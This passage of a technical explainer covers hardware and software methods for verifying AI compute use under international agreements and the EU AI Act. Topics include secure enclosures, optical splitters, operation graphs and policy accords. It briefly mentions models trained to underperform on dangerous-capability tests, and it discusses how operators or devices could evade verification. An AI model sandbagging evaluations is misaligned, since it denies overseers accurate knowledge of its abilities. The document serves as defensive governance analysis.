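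The enclosures would also have to release up to 1,200 watts of heat for each B200. A larger enclosure is easier to fit around existing equipment, but it contains more hardware that can fail. From Meta's records, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, an eight-GPU server would have a failure about every nine months, a 72-GPU rack about once a month, and the thousand declared accelerators once every two days. Some failures may need only a restart, and spare accelerators inside the enclosure could replace others. The verifier would still need to supervise repairs, because they would give the operator an excuse to open the enclosure.

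### How long deployment would take

An analysis by the research institute Epoch AI suggests that a new generation of accelerators takes 2.7–3.9 years to make the old one uncompetitive for frontier development. Petrie and Aarne add 1–4 years for manufacturers to include guarantee processors in all the leading designs, for a total of 3.7–7.9 years from when manufacturers begin work.

Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, when the estimate appeared, the earliest date would be the end of 2028. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready by 2027, in time for the largest new data centres. Ansari cites a similar forecast of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for widespread use, or 5.5–8 years in total. Both estimates would be longer if companies replaced their accelerators more slowly. Older accelerators would keep working after they stopped being competitive, so an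 agreement would need another way to monitor them.

This delay is the main argument for adding hardware to existing servers. Petrie and Aarne think a basic tamper-evident enclosure could be ready within one to three years and take 2–10 person-years to develop. They estimate another 2–4 person-years for studying existing network cards, 10–40 for designing an open guarantee processor, and 38 for the operation graph and its automatic checks. The total is 52–92 person-years, not including the work of integrating the parts.

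Added hardware is easier to detach from the accelerator than built-in circuits are. Someone would also have to guard the accelerators from the time they leave the factory until they receive their guarantee processors, since an operator could divert some on the way.

### When each side fears the other's chip

If one state makes the guarantee processors, a rival that has to install them may fear that the hardware will copy its weights or shut down its accelerators in a crisis. If the rival makes them, the other state may fear a hidden flaw that allows false reports. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state that influences an enclosure's design so that a particular laser attack will work.

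One solution is to publish the chip design and let both sides scan randomly chosen chips to check that they match it. Petrie and colleagues also propose that all the parties monitor the supply chain. The two sides could go further by using FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Crowd Supply, a platform for open hardware projects, explains that users can create and inspect these configurations with readily available tools. An FPGA's regular structure may also make physical changes easier to find. Because many configurations can do the same job, a saboteur at the factory would have trouble predicting which part of the chip to alter.

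Another option is to put three processors from different manufacturers beside each accelerator and accept the majority's answer. One corrupt processor then couldn't approve a false claim by itself. But it might still leak data, and Petrie and Aarne warn that each additional supplier is a possible source of sabotage.

Both sides also need control over software updates, which could introduce a back door long after the inspection. A guarantee processor could require signatures from, say, five of seven named parties before it accepts an update. This prevents any one party from changing the rules, but it also lets any three block an urgent security fix.

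Inspection may not be enough against a state. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could hide a flaw in a circuit design bought from another company, alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors, or swap the chip during packaging. A later update could not repair these flaws.

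Cankaya and colleagues avoid the need for a jointly trusted processor by using passive optical splitters. A splitter divides the light in a fibre so that two devices receive the same signal. It has no processor or software. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, prevent the observer from interfering with the signal. In their gateway for hashing a data centre's traffic, the process works as follows:

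1. The verifier's processor hashes the traffic and sends the hashes down a fibre.
2. A splitter gives the operator a copy. The operator computes the same hashes from its own data and checks that the fibre carries nothing else.
3. The operator's device passes the hashes on at fixed times, so that the verifier's processor can't hide messages in their timing.
4. Another splitter lets the verifier check that the operator's device didn't change the hashes.

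Each side has to trust only its own equipment. Where the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals one. They then combine the two by writing a 1 wherever the bits differ and a 0 where they match, so 1011 from the operator and 0110 from the verifier give 1101. Neither side can control the result if the other chose at random.

This works because the operator knows exactly what the verifier's processor should send. But if a guarantee processor reads private memory and reports that a workload follows the rules, the verifier can't check that report without the private data. Cankaya and colleagues leave such judgments to a separate facility that reruns the work. They suggest the facility could use the same hardware as the operator without trusting that hardware, with network taps to control what information leaves.

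Splitters also depend on physical control of the building. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) stresses that network taps must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. An interlock inside a sealed enclosure relies less on the rest of the building and, unlike a splitter, can stop forbidden work. But splitters have a clear advantage for checking traffic in existing data centres, because rival states don't have to agree on a chip both would trust.

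### What exists so far

No complete guarantee processor, with an interlock and a secure enclosure, appears to be in use. In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip counting of operations as still requiring research and cited an earlier finding that no working prototypes existed. Petrie and Aarne's reports, commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA, outline a development programme, but it is only a proposal.

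Some of the parts are further along in development. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors an accelerator through detailed power measurements. TamperSec, a start-up, is developing secure enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advertisement for the company, jonathan h claims that its product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to a chip, but this is not independent evidence that it works.

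The working system most similar to an interlock may be ccAI (Wang, 2025), a prototype that processes the PCIe packets travelling to and from an AI accelerator to protect the user's data. It shows that a security device can sit on this path, but it doesn't check an operator's declaration.

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their gateway in Python at about 39 megabits a second. A typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans network traffic at 100 gigabits a second, so that speed looks achievable.

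## From a verified graph to a rule about AI

Suppose all the earlier checks succeed and the verifier has a complete and accurate operation graph for the thousand declared accelerators. Rules on AI use words such as "train" and "evaluate", so someone has to define those words in terms of the multiplications, additions and transfers in the graph. Petrie and colleagues expect devices to check some claims automatically, but only technically precise ones, and a claim that a model is "safe" may never be precise enough.

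### Five properties, from easier to harder

The easiest property to find is how many accelerators worked together. Every transfer in the graph has a sender and a receiver, so the verifier can follow the transfers and count the accelerators it reaches. The rule has to set a minimum amount of traffic, because otherwise a single short message would make two clusters count as one. Petrie and colleagues suggest that operators with only small clusters, and little bandwidth to the outside, might not have to prove much more. A data-centre owner could use the same evidence to show that all the chips it bought are connected in its data centre and none have gone elsewhere.

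To count the operations behind an output, such as a set of weights, the verifier follows the graph backwards from that output and adds up every operation, counting each one once. This is more exact than the logs that interlocks exchange, because it leaves out earlier work that could have influenced the result but didn't. The verifier still needs to know what computation went into data from outside. Human decisions also aren't recorded in the graph. If an engineer tests ten versions of a model and keeps the best, no operation connects the other nine to the one kept.

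Training with updates like w − η × g is called gradient descent, and it appears in the graph as the path from XᵀG into new weights described earlier. But a checker that looked only at W could miss a common kind of fine-tuning, in which the developer leaves W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes XW + XAB. If A is 8,192 × 16 and B is 16 × 8,192, together they contain 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. To catch this, the checker has to examine every block that carries information from one batch to later ones.

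A developer can also train a model without gradients by changing its weights at random, running forward passes to see which changes lower the loss, and keeping those changes. A rule limited to gradient descent wouldn't cover this method, even though the model still learns from data.

Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise. The model generates answers, a person or program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest version, the change in the weights is

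η × score × gradient of the answer's log-probability

where the log-probability measures how likely the model was to give that answer. The graph should show a loop from the weights to the answers, the scores and back to the weights. But if every score is 1 or 0, multiplying by the score has the same effect as throwing away the answers that scored 0. What remains is ordinary fine-tuning on the answers that scored 1, and the only sign of reinforcement learning is that the model wrote them itself. The scores may also come from people, or from an ordinary processor that runs the model's code against a set of tests, so the verifier needs the host's records too.

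Petrie and colleagues think devices could in principle detect reinforcement learning, but they doubt that a yes-or-no answer would be very useful today. It would become more useful if researchers learned how a model's safety depends on its training methods.

The hardest property to verify is whether someone ran an evaluation properly. The graph can show that a model with a given hash answered a given set of questions, and that a given program scored the answers. As in the attested audits described earlier, the model's owner would not have to reveal its weights to the evaluator, or the evaluator its questions to the owner. Devices could also confirm that the tests took place at regular intervals during training.

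A test can still be misleading if the model had too few attempts or lacked tools that users would give it. The developer might also have trained the model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which Petrie and colleagues call a very difficult open problem. A graph of the whole training run would show that training only as more fine-tuning on data with a certain hash. Someone would have to read the data to find the deliberately wrong answers.

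### Where the graph starts and stops

Some workloads fit these categories badly, and their classification depends on which machines and dates the graph covers.

Suppose that on the declared day the operator saves ten billion tokens of M's answers. At 2 FLOPs per weight per token, generating them took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOPs. The day's graph shows only serving. Six months later, the operator trains a new model on the answers in another data centre, where the graph begins with a file of text. Each graph is accurate for its own data centre, but the verifier needs both to see that M's serving contributed to the new model, so it has to keep the first one for six months. No measurement on the declared day could have shown whether the answers would become training data, because the operator might not yet have decided.

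In reinforcement learning, most of the computation can be inference. Suppose a model generates n tokens for every token it trains on. Per weight, generation takes 2n FLOPs and training takes 6, so the share of inference is

2n ÷ (2n + 6)

This gives 25% if the developer trains on every token, 77% if it trains on one in ten, and 97% if it trains on one in a hundred. The share of machine time would usually be higher, because decode leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

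If the operator generates the text in nine data centres and updates the weights in a tenth, the nine graphs show a model answering prompts. The main clue in them is that new weights keep arriving, which the operator could explain as routine software releases. The tenth graph shows fine-tuning on text from outside the data centre. A verifier has to join the graphs to see that the model is being trained on the text it generates. Classifying each cluster by its most common operation would accurately label nine of them as inference but hide their part in the training run.

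A model can also update stored numbers while it serves users. In some language models, which use linear attention, each token adds the product of a column and a row of numbers to a matrix used to process later tokens. For a single token, the weight gradient XᵀG is also a column multiplied by a row. In one variant of linear attention, the addition is exactly one step of gradient descent on a small prediction error. A checker that searched for gradient updates would find huge numbers of them in ordinary serving.

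This differs from training, as most people use the word, in how long the block lasts. The server normally discards the block when the conversation ends. If the operator kept it and loaded it for the next user, the model would be learning from its users. A graph of only one conversation would look the same in both cases, so the rule would have to specify how long a change may last before it counts as training.

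### The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations

One rule in the European Union's AI Act depends on such definitions. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOPs. The model's provider can contest this presumption. PPC Land (2025), a trade news site, reports that providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, and include their estimate and method.

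These duties are still in force. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains that the amendments of July 2026 mainly postponed rules on high-risk systems and did not suspend those on general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains what to count. The details here come from that 2025 text, which may not be the latest version. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the date on the 2025 text. This may be a slip or may refer to a revision.

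As a general rule, the provider must count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, even data the provider throws away. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the computation used to generate all 100. An operation counts the same in every number format.

Suppose a developer trains a new model with 100 billion weights, partly on text written by M. M has 70 billion weights, and its original training used 15 trillion tokens. With invented but plausible quantities, the count would be:

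| Work | Operations (× 10^24) | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the new model on 13.5 trillion tokens | 8.1 | Yes |
| M writes 10 trillion tokens of private text, and the developer uses 1 trillion | 1.4 | Yes, including the discarded text |
| The new model writes 5 trillion tokens for reinforcement learning | 1.0 | Yes, by the same reasoning |
| Updates on 1 trillion of those tokens | 0.6 | Yes |
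| Computing activations a second time to save memory | 2.9 | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | 2.0 | No |
| Safety tests | 0.1 | No |
| Original training of M | 6.3 | No, if M is only a parent model in distillation |

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The counted work comes to 1.11 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold.

A complete graph supplies all the quantities in the table, but simply following it back from the finished weights gives the wrong total. The verifier would have to remove the repeated activations and M's original training. It would also miss the discarded text, because no operation connects that text to the new weights. The remaining total would be

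8.1 + 0.14 + 0.2 + 0.6 ≈ 9.0

which is below the threshold. To find the missing operations, the verifier has to start from the machines that generated the text and identify the answers that the developer rejected.

The graph is more helpful for showing whether weights or text passed from M to the new model. If the developer had built the new model from M's weights, M's training would count and the total would rise to about 1.6 × 10^25, even without the generated text.

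Other parts of the count depend on facts outside the graph. If M's text were publicly accessible, its 1.4 × 10^24 operations would no longer count and the total would fall to 9.7 × 10^24, below the threshold, although the accelerators had done the same work. The exemption for tests covers only purely diagnostic ones, and a forward pass looks the same whatever its purpose. The exemption for failed experiments covers lessons learnt by humans, so it is unclear whether it applies when an AI system reads the results and adjusts the next run. The annex also excludes training a reward model, which scores answers in reinforcement learning, but its list doesn't include the computation needed to run one.

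According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies M becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of M's original training compute, which here would be 2.1 × 10^24 operations. A graph of the modification shows how much compute the company used, but M's original total has to come from M's developer.

None of this requires a provider to produce a graph. The provider can estimate its compute with the compute-accounting formula given earlier or the rule of thumb of 6 operations per weight per token. In its own best judgement, the estimate should be accurate to within 30%, and it must document its assumptions. These requirements suit a provider that the regulator broadly trusts, but they would give a rival state little reason to trust the estimate.

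### Keeping the graph secret

An operation graph detailed enough to answer these questions would be valuable to a competitor. The dimensions in a single entry reveal the width of a layer. The full graph also gives the number of layers and experts, the batch size, the optimiser and its settings, and how many generated answers the developer rejects for each one it keeps. Hashes hide the weights and data, but the graph still reveals much of how to make a similar model.

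One solution is to check the graph locally and release only a verdict, such as that the number of operations behind a model stayed below a limit. In the strictest version that Petrie and colleagues describe, the verifier learns only that a set of devices followed the agreed rules up to a certain date.

The parties would have to fix the questions in advance, because if the verifier could ask whether a model used fewer than X operations for any X it chose, ten questions would narrow the answer to about a thousandth of the original range. The verifier also has to trust the devices. The method works only for properties that software can decide, so it is well suited to checking cluster sizes and operation counts, but much less suited to checking whether an evaluation was fair.

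Delayed disclosure, described earlier as an option for manual audits, lets people make such judgments. But a two-year-old training method could still help a rival that is three years behind, so this option is poorly suited to an agreement between competing states.

A neutral facility could examine the full graph immediately and release only its conclusions. Petrie and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement in which the verifier's representative reads the records in a controlled environment and takes away only what they can remember. The operator watches to make sure the representative doesn't look for unrelated secrets. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an AI agent might eventually do the reading, which would give a stronger guarantee that only the conclusion gets out. A neutral facility could also rerun an evaluation or inspect suspicious training data, and a verdict from the operator's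 data centre can't replace those checks. But Baker and colleagues still list building a facility that both sides can physically secure as an unsolved problem.

The most practical approach for an international agreement is probably to use local verdicts for routine checks and a neutral facility for both disputes and a random sample of runs. The facility would then need to see only a small part of each operator's work.

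### When coarse evidence is enough

Checking many rules may not require a graph. The thousand declared H100s would take 117 days to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, at their full 16-bit speed, and about 58 days in the 8-bit format. So a verifier who knows only the number and type of chips can be sure, without seeing the operator's code or data, that no training run started from scratch on these machines alone crosses the threshold in its first month.

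Cost is another drawback of the graph. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne put the acceptable burden at 1–2% of costs in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with high-level support. A system that records every operation is hard to justify for a rule that tolerates a 30% error. Baker and colleagues also describe evidence that needs no new hardware, including whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Staff may know the purpose of a job, which the graph doesn't show. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

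But counting chips is much less informative for large operators. A fleet of 100,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about 28 hours at full speed, or three days at 40% utilisation. If a company needs a fleet that large to serve its users, it can't use chip counts or meter readings to show that it didn't also train a model above the threshold. Most proposed agreements are mainly concerned with such companies. These measurements also put only an upper bound on the amount of work done and don't identify the kind of work, so they can't confirm that a developer used only approved data or tested a model before deploying it.

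A reasonable rule could start with coarse evidence and require more detail only when an operator has enough computing capacity to hide a violation. Small operators would then avoid most of the cost and loss of secrecy.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" and the White House accord require

"Pacing the Frontier" is an open letter from employees of leading AI companies, published in July 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and that both companies endorsed it. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they don't call for a slowdown now.

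The letter doesn't specify a verification method or require companies to produce any evidence. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi, reprints its full text with statements from signatories. One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wants the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination". Compute-graph attestation could contribute to that, and the letter could lead to funding for it. Attestation would also be relevant to an objection from the economist Christian Catalini, quoted in The Next Web, who asks why China would wait if American companies slowed down.

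The evidence needed for a pacing rule would depend on what "pacing" means. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the term to mean controlling when developers create AI systems above a specified level of capability. A verified graph could be used to enforce a limit on operations as a proxy for capability, but measuring capability directly would require evaluations.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, NVIDIA, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes four layers of controls and audits. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team makes sure the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator then assesses the same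 controls, and a board committee oversees the whole process.

The accord doesn't require evidence from accelerators either. It sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company's auditor checks whether the company's own controls work as intended, which doesn't by itself show that the company has declared all its computing. An auditor could ask for an operation graph, but the company would be free to offer other evidence.

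The companies have agreed to meet to set standards. According to the accord's text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, it may also make sense to turn these steps into law later. The standards or a law could require hardware evidence, but the accord itself contains no limit on computing or training for that evidence to verify.
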